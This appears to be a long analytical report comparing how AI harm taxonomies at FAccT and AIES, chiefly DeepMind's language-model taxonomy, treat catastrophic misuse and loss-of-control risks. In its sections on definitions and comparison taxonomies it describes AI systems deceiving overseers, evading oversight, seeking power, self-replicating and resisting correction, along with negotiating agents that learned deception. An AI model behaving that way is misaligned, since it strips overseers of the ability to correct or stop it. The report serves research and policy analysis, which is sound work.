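# How harm taxonomies at FAccT and AIES treat catastrophic and loss-of-control risks

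## Harm taxonomies, the two conferences and the risks in question

A harm taxonomy for artificial intelligence is an ordered list of the kinds of harm that AI systems may cause, usually with a definition and some examples of each. Several widely cited lists appeared at two annual academic conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Typical entries are discrimination, loss of privacy and misinformation. Governments and AI companies have also drawn up lists, with entries such as help with building biological weapons and AI systems that nobody can stop. The conference lists treat weapons and loss of control very unevenly. Some give them a category, others set them aside or argue against them, and some do not mention them.

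### The two conferences

FAccT began as a series of workshops. NeurIPS's programme entry for the 2014 workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, describes its subject as the role of machine learning in consequential decisions in commerce, employment, healthcare, education and policing. It cites a White House review from that year, which warned that decisions based on big data could have discriminatory effects. In February 2018 the organizers held a full conference, then called FAT*, at the New York University Law School. They expected more than 450 people and invited work from computer science, statistics, the social sciences and law, according to FAT* (2018). The first papers were published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. FAccT records in a historical note that the conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery in 2019. It took its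 present name in January 2020, according to the by-laws of FAccT (2023). Its community therefore formed around systems that were already making decisions about people and the question of who is accountable for those decisions.

AIES has a more mixed origin. The ACM founded it with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and the founding notice, ACM SIGAI's *New Conference*, lists value alignment (getting AI systems to act on human values) alongside data bias, regulation and the displacement of workers. According to AIES's *Program Guide* (2018), the sponsors of the first meeting included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute, two organizations concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The meeting opened with a public panel on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". It also had a session on bias and fairness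 and one on value alignment, which included a paper on AI systems that resist correction.

The usual view of both conferences as venues for research on documented discrimination fits FAccT better than AIES. If an AIES taxonomy omits loss of control, the reason is probably not that the idea was unfamiliar at the conference, though a programme from 2018 doesn't show what later authors had read.

### What a taxonomy is for

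Whether a risk appears on a list can affect whether AI developers have to assess it. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, model providers under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. Providers should also look for other risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but they have to identify those themselves.

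Developers work from similar lists. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that leading AI companies' safety frameworks generally assess certain capabilities, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, places CBRN, advanced cyber and advanced autonomous behaviour within the current consensus. Auditors check a system against a written standard, so nobody is assigned to look for a harm that the standard omits. Public institutes divide limited staff and money among risks. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the Korea AI Safety Institute has loss of control in its mandate, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as CBRN and cybersecurity.

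Harm is the damage itself, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a hazard is something that could cause harm but may never do so. Regulators need shared definitions of these terms to pool reports across borders. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) therefore separates "AI incidents", in which harm has occurred, from "AI hazards", in which it could. The accompanying article, OECD's *Name it to tame it*, lists the harms that make an event an incident: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

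Chin places the hazard a step earlier, in the model. In his biological example, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The capability is dual-use because the same model might be used for medical research and never hurt anyone.

A strict taxonomy of harms has a place for death and injury but may have none for loss of control. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, note that most writers treat loss of control as a dangerous state that may lead to harm, though they cite one who counts losing control over an AI as a psychological harm in itself. An author could therefore leave loss of control off a list of harms without having a view on how likely it is.

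### Misuse, capability and catastrophe

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, for example through a biological, chemical or large-scale cyber attack. It is the extreme end of the category that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls malicious use, which also includes scams and blackmail.

Sources disagree on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Chin gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Its threshold for people harmed is tens of thousands of times lower than Chin's example. According to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, the harm counts if it results from a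 model providing expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The California definition therefore covers both misuse and loss of control. Whether a taxonomy includes catastrophic risk may depend on whether one uses this definition or has events such as pandemics in mind.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could enable severe harm, whether or not anyone has yet used it that way. Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities relevant to loss of control:

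- acting and planning autonomously;
- deception;
- inferring what people believe and intend;
- situational awareness, such as recognizing a test;
- evading oversight;
- persuasion;
- autonomous replication, that is, making and maintaining copies of itself.

All seven capabilities are defined by observable outputs and their effects, with no assumption about consciousness. No single capability is enough to cause a loss of control. The system would also need a propensity to use its capabilities against human intentions, and people would have to deploy it where it had the access and opportunity to do damage.

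Existential risks are the most extreme catastrophic risks. Chin defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent dystopia would also qualify. A pandemic that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential.

### Where definitions of loss of control part

Loss of control is the hardest of these terms to define. Definitions differ on whether it must be irreversible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organization Apollo Research, reviewed the existing definitions and found that the EU Code's does not necessarily imply irreversibility, whereas the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report required that there be no clear path to regaining control. The 2026 edition's chapter on the subject describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or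 impossible", but its glossary keeps the older wording.

Researchers also disagree about how severe an event must be to count as loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 chapter's definition because it reserves the term for catastrophic and existential cases, which call for a different emergency response. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), by contrast, points out that a chatbot that gets round a guardrail is technically a loss of control event. Stix and colleagues address this by proposing three degrees. "Deviation" covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. They derived the degrees by plotting 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, using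 economic impact as a stand-in for both. They do not claim that the boundaries are exact.

Writers also disagree about how capable the AI must be. Some have in mind systems more intelligent than humans, and some speak explicitly of superintelligence. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, require much less capability. They complain that the literature discusses loss of control at length without first establishing what control is, and they define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and this has long been possible. The definition is a useful corrective if the worry is about human life going badly, but it is too broad for comparing taxonomies. A person whom an algorithm wrongly refuses a benefit has lost some ability to achieve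 her goals, so almost every list of AI harms would include loss of control somewhere.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control. Barrett and colleagues also consider speed, from a sudden breakout to disempowerment over years. The classification of a text is most open to dispute when it describes slow, passive loss of control, which is close to familiar taxonomy entries on over-reliance and human autonomy.

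In the later sections, loss of control means, much as it does in the EU Code, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, whether this happens suddenly or gradually. The loss need not be permanent or involve superintelligence. An ordinary malfunction does not count, and over-reliance counts only where a paper describes people who could not take back control of the decisions if they tried.

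### What a taxonomy of catastrophe contains

For contrast, it helps to have in view a taxonomy that its authors built for catastrophic risk from the start. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort the field into four categories according to the source of the danger:

- Malicious use, where the cause is intentional. It includes bioterrorism, the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents, propaganda, censorship and surveillance.
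- AI race, where the cause is environmental or structural. Competition pushes armies towards autonomous weapons and automated warfare, and companies towards mass automation and dependence on AI.
- Organizational risks, where the cause is accidental. A company with a weak safety culture might leak a dangerous model or let someone steal it.
- Rogue AIs, where the cause is internal to the system. It might pursue a flawed objective to extremes, drift towards new goals, seek power or deceive its overseers.

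Catastrophic misuse has its own category here. Loss of control appears in three of the four categories, since people may deliberately release an uncontrollable system, cede control under competitive pressure, or fail to control a system more intelligent than they are.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a different method from that of a conference paper on documented harm. They begin by asking what could go wrong, and they include scenarios that are mutually incompatible. They concede that the AI systems of 2023 could not yet contribute to every risk on the list. Some of their material is empirical. For example, they describe how researchers in 2022 altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity and had 40,000 candidate chemical agents within six hours, though making a weapon from a candidate molecule would take further work. Much of the rest is argument and illustrative stories.

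The paper also has omissions from a FAccT perspective. Its executive summary does not include discrimination, the founding concern of the FAT/ML workshops, among the specific risks. The paper does cover surveillance, propaganda and unemployment, which would fit on a FAccT list, but it treats them mainly as steps towards catastrophe. Any taxonomy built for one purpose will look incomplete when judged by another, so an omission needs interpreting before anyone criticizes it.

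### Five treatments of a risk

A taxonomy can treat a risk in five ways. The examples below all use the same imaginary paper on chatbots and the same risk, that a chatbot helps someone grow a dangerous pathogen.

| Treatment | Decision rule | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Named | The risk has its own category or subcategory. | The paper has a heading, "Help with weapons of mass harm", and defines it. |
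| Folded in | The risk occurs in the classification only as an example under another heading. | "Harmful advice" covers wrong drug doses, unsafe diets and instructions for growing a pathogen. |
| Referred elsewhere | The authors mention the risk but leave it to other literature or later work, without arguing against it. | "Biosecurity researchers study pathogens; our list concerns everyday use." |
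| Rejected | The authors exclude the risk and argue that it is unreal, too speculative or a distraction. | "We exclude pathogens, because a library offers the same help." |
| Absent | The authors do not mention the risk. | The list ends with bad medical advice, and pathogens come up nowhere. |

A reader applying the rule checks the paper's classification first. A risk that appears there is named or folded in, whatever doubts the authors express in their discussion. If the risk is missing, the reader turns to the scope statement, where the authors say what they cover and leave out, and then to the rest of the paper. If the authors argue against the risk, it counts as rejected, even if they also point to other literature. If they only limit their scope, for example to systems now in use, it counts as referred elsewhere. Each risk gets its own verdict, since a paper may name cyberattacks and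 have nothing on loss of control. If a broad heading such as "malicious use" contains only fraud and harassment, catastrophic misuse is absent.

A risk may be missing from a taxonomy because the authors never discussed it or because they considered and rejected it. Authors may leave a risk undiscussed because their records held no case of it, because they were writing about a narrower technology, or because it never occurred to them. None of this is evidence that they thought the risk small, and a critic of the field who cites it as such misrepresents them. Authors who reject a risk give reasons, which readers can check. Treating a rejection as an oversight is also unfair to the authors, because they did consider the risk and their case deserves an answer.

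The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, explaining that they meant to complement other assessments, including a United Nations scientific panel. In the table's terms, they referred bias elsewhere. If they had dropped bias without explanation, it would have counted as absent, and a suspicious reader might have concluded that they had stopped caring about it.

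### How the taxonomies were chosen

The following sections cover taxonomies presented at FAccT or AIES, along with some from elsewhere that are included for comparison and labeled as such. All of them are either widely cited or recent. The widely cited ones are those that other researchers build on, and the recent ones are included so that the field isn't judged by what was known several years ago. Because the selection is not a random sample, the number of taxonomies that include a risk doesn't estimate that risk's share of either conference's output. Larger collections, such as the AI Risk Repository begun at MIT, are better suited to counting.

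## How DeepMind's language-model taxonomy limits itself to current capabilities

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next, which lets it write text. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published two versions of its taxonomy of language-model risks, both written by the same 23 people. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021) is a long preprint released in December 2021. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato et al., 2022) is a shorter, reorganized version presented at FAccT in June 2022.

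Neither version of the taxonomy has a category for loss of control, or for biological or chemical weapons. The authors say they left out loss of control because they were writing about the language models that existed at the time, and they refer readers elsewhere for risks that depend on far more capable systems. They don't mention biological or chemical weapons.

### How the authors arrived at the list

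According to the FAccT paper, the work began with workshops and discussions among DeepMind researchers, who used horizon scanning, a method for spotting problems before they arise. They then reviewed the literature, partly to check that the workshops had left no gaps. The review covered sociotechnical research, gender studies, philosophy and political science, technical work on safety and robustness, policy papers, civil society reports and news articles. The preprint describes a different order, in which the authors first collected risks from the literature and then added more from their own experience.

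Both accounts include AI safety research among their sources, so the authors would have known about the idea of losing control of an AI system. The workshops were internal to DeepMind, and the authors don't report how many people took part or how the group chose between candidate risks.

They sorted the results into six areas. The table follows the FAccT version and keeps its division into observed and anticipated risks.

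| Risk area | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; hate speech and offensive language; exclusionary norms; lower performance for some languages and social groups | None |
| Information hazards | Leaking sensitive information | Correctly inferring sensitive information |
| Misinformation harms | False or misleading information; material harm from poor information, for example in medicine or law | None |
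| Malicious uses | Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Code for cyber security threats; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Stereotypes that an assistant's implied gender or ethnicity promotes | Overreliance on systems that seem human; exploiting trust to get private information; nudging, deception and manipulation |
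| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Environmental harm from operating the models | Inequality and worse jobs; undermining creative work; unequal access to the benefits |

Weidinger and colleagues give the total as 21, but the FAccT paper has only 20 headings. The preprint has 21. Between the two versions, they merged the entry on sensitive information, such as security secrets, into the entries on privacy, and combined the entry on advice that leads users into unethical or illegal acts with the one on other harmful advice. They also gave manipulation its own entry, separate from the extraction of private information, which left one entry fewer overall.

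### Observed and anticipated risks

The FAccT paper defines an observed risk as one for which there is already evidence in language models. An anticipated risk has not yet appeared, but the authors consider it "sufficiently likely to merit attention". The paper discusses observed risks in full, with evidence and possible remedies, and outlines anticipated ones more briefly. Of its 20 headings, ten cover observed risks and ten cover anticipated ones.

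There is concrete evidence for some observed risks. Researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-3 completed analogies by linking "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases. Its predecessor, GPT-2, reproduced people's phone numbers and email addresses from web pages in its training data, even without malicious prompting.

Disinformation shows how much judgment goes into labelling a risk as anticipated or observed. It is an anticipated risk in the preprint and an observed one in the FAccT paper, but the main evidence is the same in both. A student used GPT-3 to write a blog post that fooled many readers, and an experiment found that people could not tell machine-written fake news from fake news written by humans. Neither is a disinformation campaign, so the 2022 FAccT paper evidently counts a demonstration that a model could do the harmful thing as an observation of the risk. By that standard, a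 risk would also count as observed if a model gave real help with an attack in a laboratory test, even if nobody was harmed.

Unequal access to the benefits of language models went the other way, from observed to anticipated. The authors explain neither change.

The condition about likelihood is new in the 2022 FAccT version. In the 2021 preprint, the authors label a risk as anticipated when further work is needed to show that it occurs in the real world, and they add a standard note under each such risk asking for more analysis of how likely it is. A risk could therefore be listed in the preprint before anyone had judged its likelihood. In the FAccT version, a risk must be likely enough to be listed, but the authors give no threshold or procedure for deciding this.

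### Two statements of scope

In the preprint's limitations section, Weidinger and colleagues exclude risks that they expect to depend on "capabilities that are several years in the future", such as those that would need several step changes beyond the best existing models. They note that the literature on existential risk and AI safety deals with some of these, and cite two papers, including Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) on how to confine a powerful AI that only answers questions. They separately exclude anything that depends on superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human level, as described in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

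In the FAccT version Weidinger and colleagues write that they focus on "risks appearing in current state of the art LMs", where LMs are language models. They add that many of these risks overlap with longer-term concerns, and for risks from superintelligence and from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, they refer readers to three works:

- Bostrom's *Superintelligence*;
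- a 2018 review of the AGI safety literature by Everitt, Lea and Hutter;
- *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) by Kenton and colleagues, on getting agents built from language models to do what people intend.

Kenton's paper has six authors, and four of them (Kenton, Weidinger, Gabriel and Irving) also co-wrote the taxonomy, so they were writing about the alignment of language models elsewhere while leaving it out of the taxonomy. In the terms of the earlier table, both versions are a clear case of referring loss of control elsewhere. Neither text argues that the risk is unreal or that people should stop working on it.

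The taxonomy also excludes several of FAccT's own concerns, because it covers harm from operating a language model but not harm from producing one. It leaves the working conditions of data labellers, the ethics of hardware supply chains and the environmental cost of training to other literature, including Bender and colleagues' *Stochastic Parrots* paper for the last of these. The sentence on superintelligence is therefore no more a snub to AI safety than the sentence on data labellers is a snub to labour rights.

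Applying the 2021 scope rule requires forecasting when a capability will arrive, while applying the 2022 rule requires looking only at existing models, which seems stricter. Yet half the entries in the 2022 taxonomy describe harms that nobody had seen in those models, so the rule can't require that a harm has already happened. The natural reading is that it requires only that the kind of model exists.

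The authors do not apply even this limit strictly. In both versions, they suggest that future language models might combine scattered data to work out a military strategy or a business secret, a capability they did not attribute to existing models. They accepted modest extrapolation, so the preprint's reference to several step changes probably describes their practice better than the FAccT wording does.

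### What the horizon removes and what the likelihood test removes

A risk can therefore be left out of the 2022 taxonomy because it requires capabilities beyond its horizon or because the authors think it too unlikely. Disputing the first judgment requires evidence of what models can do or will soon be able to do, while disputing the second requires evidence that people would use the capability or that safeguards would fail.

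The authors name superintelligence as a risk that the taxonomy's limit to current capabilities excludes. The text doesn't show whether other risks are missing for the same reason. For example, it doesn't cover a chatbot that helps someone grow a dangerous pathogen. The authors might have thought the models of 2021 were too unreliable for this, or that few people would try, or the case may never have come up in the workshops.

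The likelihood test also raises a problem for catastrophic risks. Risk depends on severity as well as probability, so a threshold on probability alone will exclude rare but enormous harms while keeping common, small ones. The phrase "to merit attention" softens this somewhat. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an offensive joke may not merit attention, while the same chance of a pandemic plainly does, so a reader could take the threshold to fall as the stakes rise. The authors take that view when they discuss how safe a model has to be, where they expect stricter requirements in higher-stakes domains, but they don't say whether they applied it when choosing which risks to list.

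Weidinger and colleagues also limit the taxonomy by type of system. They cover "raw" language models and exclude models that combine language with vision or robotics, as well as risks that depend on a particular application, with an exception for general conversational agents. Much of the concern about loss of control is about systems that plan, use tools and act over long periods. Developers build these systems by putting a language model inside a larger program, which makes them applications in the paper's sense. The restriction to raw models would therefore have excluded many of the risks of autonomous agents even if the taxonomy had no time horizon.

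There is still a fair case for limiting the taxonomy to current capabilities. One aim of the preprint was to guide people already working on language models and to make the risks "actionable". A team that has to filter training data next month gets little help from a discussion of superintelligence. The evidence is also better for existing models, since researchers can test them. Specialists were already writing about the longer-term problems.

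The FAccT paper's remarks on responsibility, however, weigh against limiting the taxonomy to current capabilities. The paper notes that research can turn into products quickly, which leaves outsiders little time to prepare, and that some risks are easier to address early in research than late in product development. If this is true of hate speech in training data, it is presumably true of dangerous capabilities too, and adding a risk to the list only once the capability exists gives up some of the advantage of foresight. This objection applies more strongly to an organization that uses the list as its only guide than to the paper itself, which directs readers to the literature on longer-term risks.

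### How weapons left the heading

The two versions differ on weapons. One of the preprint's four entries on malicious use is titled "Assisting code generation for cyber attacks, weapons, or malicious use". Weidinger and colleagues worry that coding tools could produce malware or help to write code for "harmful technologies such as autonomous weapon systems". They give an invented example in which a user asks for a trojan, a malicious program in disguise, to break into the Panama Canal Authority's computer systems, and the model supplies working or nearly working code. The real evidence they cite is milder. The creators of a GPT-3-based coding assistant suggested that such tools may make it cheaper to develop malware that changes its features to escape detection.

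The FAccT paper uses the heading "Assisting code generation for cyber security threats". It keeps the point about cheaper malware and a study in which GPT-2 generated false reports of cyber threats, with the concern that such reports could distract security specialists from real vulnerabilities. It drops all the invented exchanges, including the Panama Canal one. It also removes autonomous weapons from both the heading and the text, and the authors give no reason.

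The overview table at the end of the FAccT paper lists "Weaponisation or production of malicious code" among the harms from malicious use. This is weak evidence that the authors still had autonomous weapons in mind in 2022, because the preprint's overview has almost the same phrase, and there it most naturally means turning malicious code into a weapon or producing it.

Even the preprint covers weapons more narrowly than its heading suggests. Its opening summary mentions "computer code for viruses or weapon systems", but the viruses are computer viruses, and the whole entry concerns software. The preprint does not cover biological attack, although a search for "weapons" and "viruses" might suggest that it does.

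Under the decision rule in the earlier table, both versions name cyberattack. Only the preprint comes near a catastrophic scale, with its example of a major shipping route. The FAccT entry describes cheaper malware but not how much damage it could do. The preprint also names code for autonomous weapons, which the FAccT classification omits unless one reads "weaponisation" very broadly. Neither version mentions biological or chemical attack.

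The taxonomy leaves its misuse category open. It cites a workshop which concluded that it is difficult to foresee every misuse of a language model, and it notes that further uses are possible. Its main remedy, releasing models carefully and monitoring how people use them, would work against misuses that nobody had listed. That is sensible policy, but a general warning that other misuses exist doesn't add any particular one to the list.

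### Passages that come close

Several passages in the taxonomy come close to discussing loss of control or dangerous capabilities but appear under headings about users and privacy. They matter because a keyword search would find them, and because they show how much of the subject could fit under those headings.

Deception is the most substantial case. In both versions, Weidinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which two agents negotiated in natural language. The agents used reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour to earn a reward, and learned to deceive each other although nobody had designed them to. The original researchers wrote that the agents did so "simply by trying to achieve their goals". In the FAccT paper, Weidinger and colleagues infer that conversational agents may likewise learn to exploit people's cognitive biases to reach some overarching objective.

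The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists deception and persuasion among the capabilities relevant to loss of control. The mechanism that worries researchers there, a system that misleads people because doing so serves its goal, is already present in the 2022 paper. But Weidinger and colleagues place the experiment under human-computer interaction and have in mind a user whom a chatbot manipulates. Writers on loss of control worry that a system would deceive its developers and overseers, who would then fail to notice that they need to correct it. The taxonomy leaves out these consequences for oversight.

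The taxonomy also comes close to discussing catastrophic or loss-of-control risks in its section on misinformation. The FAccT paper says that a false belief caused by a language model may threaten a person's autonomy and even pose "downstream AI safety risks", citing Kenton and colleagues. It gives no example, but the preprint adds one, in which people overestimate what a language model can do. The quoted phrase acknowledges a link to AI safety, but only in a single clause that describes no particular event.

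The preprint goes further on overreliance. Weidinger and colleagues warn that when a chatbot seems human, users may come to trust it blindly and end up "yielding effective control", a phrase that does not appear in the FAccT version. They also argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it more heavily and suffer more when it fails. This is close to passive loss of control, but it counts as overreliance under the definition adopted earlier, because they assume that effective oversight could have prevented the harm and nothing in the passage suggests that users could not take their decisions back.

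Weidinger and colleagues use "value lock-in" to mean that a model learns the language of one community at one time and keeps reproducing its norms. This is less alarming than the term's usual meaning in writing about existential risk, which is a future in which one set of values becomes permanently entrenched. Their example is the word "queer", which was a slur until the people it targeted reclaimed it. A model trained only on older text might obstruct that kind of change. The remedies are technical and fairly ordinary, such as updating the model with newer text.

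The term "information hazard" comes from Bostrom. In the preprint the authors quote his definition, on which an information hazard is a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". Instructions for growing a pathogen would fit this exactly. The preprint's overview even refers to "safety-critical information". But the examples are about other things:

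- a person's home address, or traits that a model infers from what they write;
- a diagnosis delivered without support;
- a truthful answer to a question about methods of suicide;
- unfixed flaws in software, or a space agency's security weaknesses;
- which members of parliament would be open to a bribe;
- a military strategy.

The software flaws and the military strategy come closest to weapons, but neither concerns how to make one. The one passage elsewhere about owning weapons concerns false legal advice. The 2022 version narrows the category further, defining it in terms of "private or sensitive information", and both of the category's headings are chiefly about privacy. Bostrom's term could cover biological and chemical weapons, but the taxonomy does not apply it to them, so this report still classes them as absent.

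One of the preprint's observations does apply well to such knowledge. Researchers who publish AI work can weigh openness against security case by case, but the authors doubt that anyone can control what a language model leaks in this way. They also warn that simple restrictions could become a form of censorship or make useful information inaccessible. Both points recur in debates about models and biology.

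### The limit five years later

Weidinger and colleagues write in the preprint that they started the work in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021, and they call the result "a snapshot in time". They expect to have missed risks that will become visible only later, and they say the taxonomy will need updating.

The conference version gives less warning of this limit. It omits the preprint's dates and the word "snapshot", and it describes the taxonomy as comprehensive, whereas the preprint proposed "an initial taxonomy". The authors still call it an evolving framework, and they expect further risks to be added and anticipated risks to become observed ones. The references run to May 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, so "current state of the art" means models such as GPT-3 and DeepMind's own Gopher.

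By late 2026, "several years" have passed, so a capability that the preprint excluded because it was four years away would now fall within its scope, if its forecast was right. Programming is the obvious example. In 2021 the preprint said that a person had to intervene and tidy up a language model's code before it would run smoothly, and it raised the possibility that future tools might produce simple working code with less and less help. Coding agents that write, run and repair programs are now ordinary commercial products. The need for a skilled person at every step was part of what made the preprint's cyberattack risk remote, and that need has lessened.

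Under the EU's Code of Practice, providers must always assess four risks. The 2022 taxonomy has entries on two of them, manipulation and cyber threats, and lists all of these entries as anticipated. It has no entries on the other two, CBRN threats and loss of control, so a company using it as a checklist today would miss them.

The duty to assess these risks shows that regulators now treat them as questions about models on the market, though it doesn't prove that any model poses them. A paper on risks in current models would have to address them. If the 2022 scope rule were applied today, it would very likely produce a longer list than the published one. People could still dispute which risks pass the likelihood test, especially loss of control. Superintelligence would remain off the list because the preprint's rule excludes it by name, regardless of date.

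The taxonomy's rule of limiting itself to current capabilities still makes sense, because "current" can refer to whenever the taxonomy is read. Its list of risks, however, records what one laboratory's researchers thought worth attention in 2021 and 2022. The list doesn't represent the whole of AI ethics, nor does it show that the researchers considered catastrophic misuse impossible. It would also be unfair to blame them for failing to describe the systems of 2026, since they said the list would go out of date.

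### From listing risks to testing for them

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), which has the same lead author as the 2022 FAccT paper but a partly different team, mainly covers how to measure risks. It did not appear at FAccT or AIES and is included here for comparison. Its taxonomy of harm is separate from that of the FAccT paper, whose six areas are listed in the table above.

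The team gave up two of the earlier restrictions. They cover systems that handle images, audio and video as well as text, and they no longer confine themselves to the raw model. They propose to evaluate a system in three layers:

- Capability: what the system and its technical components do under test.
- Human interaction: what happens when people use it.
- Systemic impact: what it does to institutions, the economy or society at large.

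Misinformation is their worked example. A capability test can show how often a system makes false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on who is using the system, for what purpose, and whether the product labels its output clearly, so researchers also have to study people. Neither method can show whether public trust in the media suffers, because that depends on social norms and on institutions such as fact-checkers.

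Dangerous capabilities fit naturally into this scheme. Weidinger and colleagues list "advanced capabilities that present safety hazards" alongside stereotypes and factual errors as things a capability test can measure. The existing taxonomies they cite include work by Shevlane and colleagues (2023), who proposed testing models for extreme risks. Writing the 2022 paper meant first deciding whether a capability was near enough to discuss, whereas an evaluator can test for it directly. Someone still has to choose what to test for, and the team stress that this choice means evaluation is never neutral.

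They take their argument for the outer layers from safety engineering. Engineers once assessed a plant by examining each component for possible failures and adding up the results. This works poorly where software and people interact in many ways, because parts that have not failed individually can still combine to cause an accident. By analogy, the team regard capability tests as critical but insufficient, because whether a model's ability poses a risk depends on the context.

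This fits the International AI Safety Report's point that no capability is enough on its own to cause a loss of control. The same applies to misuse. A model that can explain a step in growing a pathogen causes harm only if a user wants to carry out that step and can get the materials. A person trying to misuse the system may also meet so much friction that they give up. The authors point out that adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, can measure that friction as well as the capability.

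The framework's three layers have no order of importance or time, and evaluators can work on them simultaneously. This matters for catastrophic risks because of when the evidence arrives. Researchers can study the systemic effects of misinformation while it spreads, and correct course, but for a pandemic or a system that nobody can stop, evidence from the outermost layer would arrive after the catastrophe. If developers waited for results from all three layers before acting, the framework would be dangerous for these risks. The paper also describes capability tests as an early indicator of harm, so for catastrophic risks a developer could reasonably act on the capability result alone and use the other layers to decide which safeguards would help.

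The paper also surveys existing tests. In a post on the work, Google DeepMind (2023) summarizes the findings as three gaps: context, specific risks and multimodality (systems that handle more than text).

Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) presented a related paper, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, at AIES. They consolidated a taxonomy of risks from multimodal systems, labelled more than 200 existing evaluations and released the labelled set as a public repository. They found that most evaluations look at the model and neglect the setting in which people use it, which they call a "context gap".

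The size of such a repository reflects what researchers have found it possible or worthwhile to test, not how likely or severe any harm is. A risk may have few tests because it is hard to measure, too dangerous to test in public, or out of fashion. The context gap also applies to dangerous capabilities. Virology questions show what a model knows, but to find out how much it would help a novice, researchers have to watch people attempt a virology task with and without it.

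## Risk lists that start from what language models cannot do

Weidinger and colleagues left some risks out because they expected the necessary capabilities to be years away. Two other FAccT papers limit the risks they cover based on claims about the technology itself. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that language models do not understand language, and *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that many AI products do not work. Neither paper lists loss of control or biological or chemical attack. Only *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* gives a reason, and only for leaving out loss of control.

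### The risks in *Stochastic Parrots*

Bender and colleagues ask whether language models can be too big. They wrote when the largest models included GPT-3 and Google's Switch-C, and they describe four kinds of cost:

- **Environmental and financial cost.** They cite an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. The people most exposed to climate change, such as residents of the Maldives, often speak languages for which nobody builds large models.
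- **Unexamined training data.** Web text overrepresents some people's views. The developers of GPT-2 collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men. Developers may also gather more text than anyone can document afterwards.
- **Misdirected research.** Researchers spend their time beating tests of language understanding with systems that, according to the authors, have none.
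- **Fluent text without meaning.** Readers take the output for the words of someone who is accountable for it, and act on it.

Most of the harms to individuals come from fluent text. A model may repeat stereotypes or abuse from its training data. Extremists could fill a message board with machine-written posts so that a potential recruit feels surrounded by like-minded people. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation system turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Separately, people can extract personal information that a model has memorized.

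"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is a risk list rather than a formal taxonomy. It does not define a set of categories, and it treats bias both as a fault of the data and as a harm from the text. It belongs alongside the taxonomies because later authors, including the DeepMind team, built on it. It is also the clearest example at FAccT of a risk list based on a theory of what language models are. Bender described it to UW News, the University of Washington's news service, as the first exhaustive review of the literature on the risks of rapidly growing language technology.

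### The argument from lack of understanding

The core of the theory comes from an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, but a language model's training data contain only the forms. The model therefore has no access to the meanings, however much data it gets. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with Harnad's 1990 comparison to someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols.

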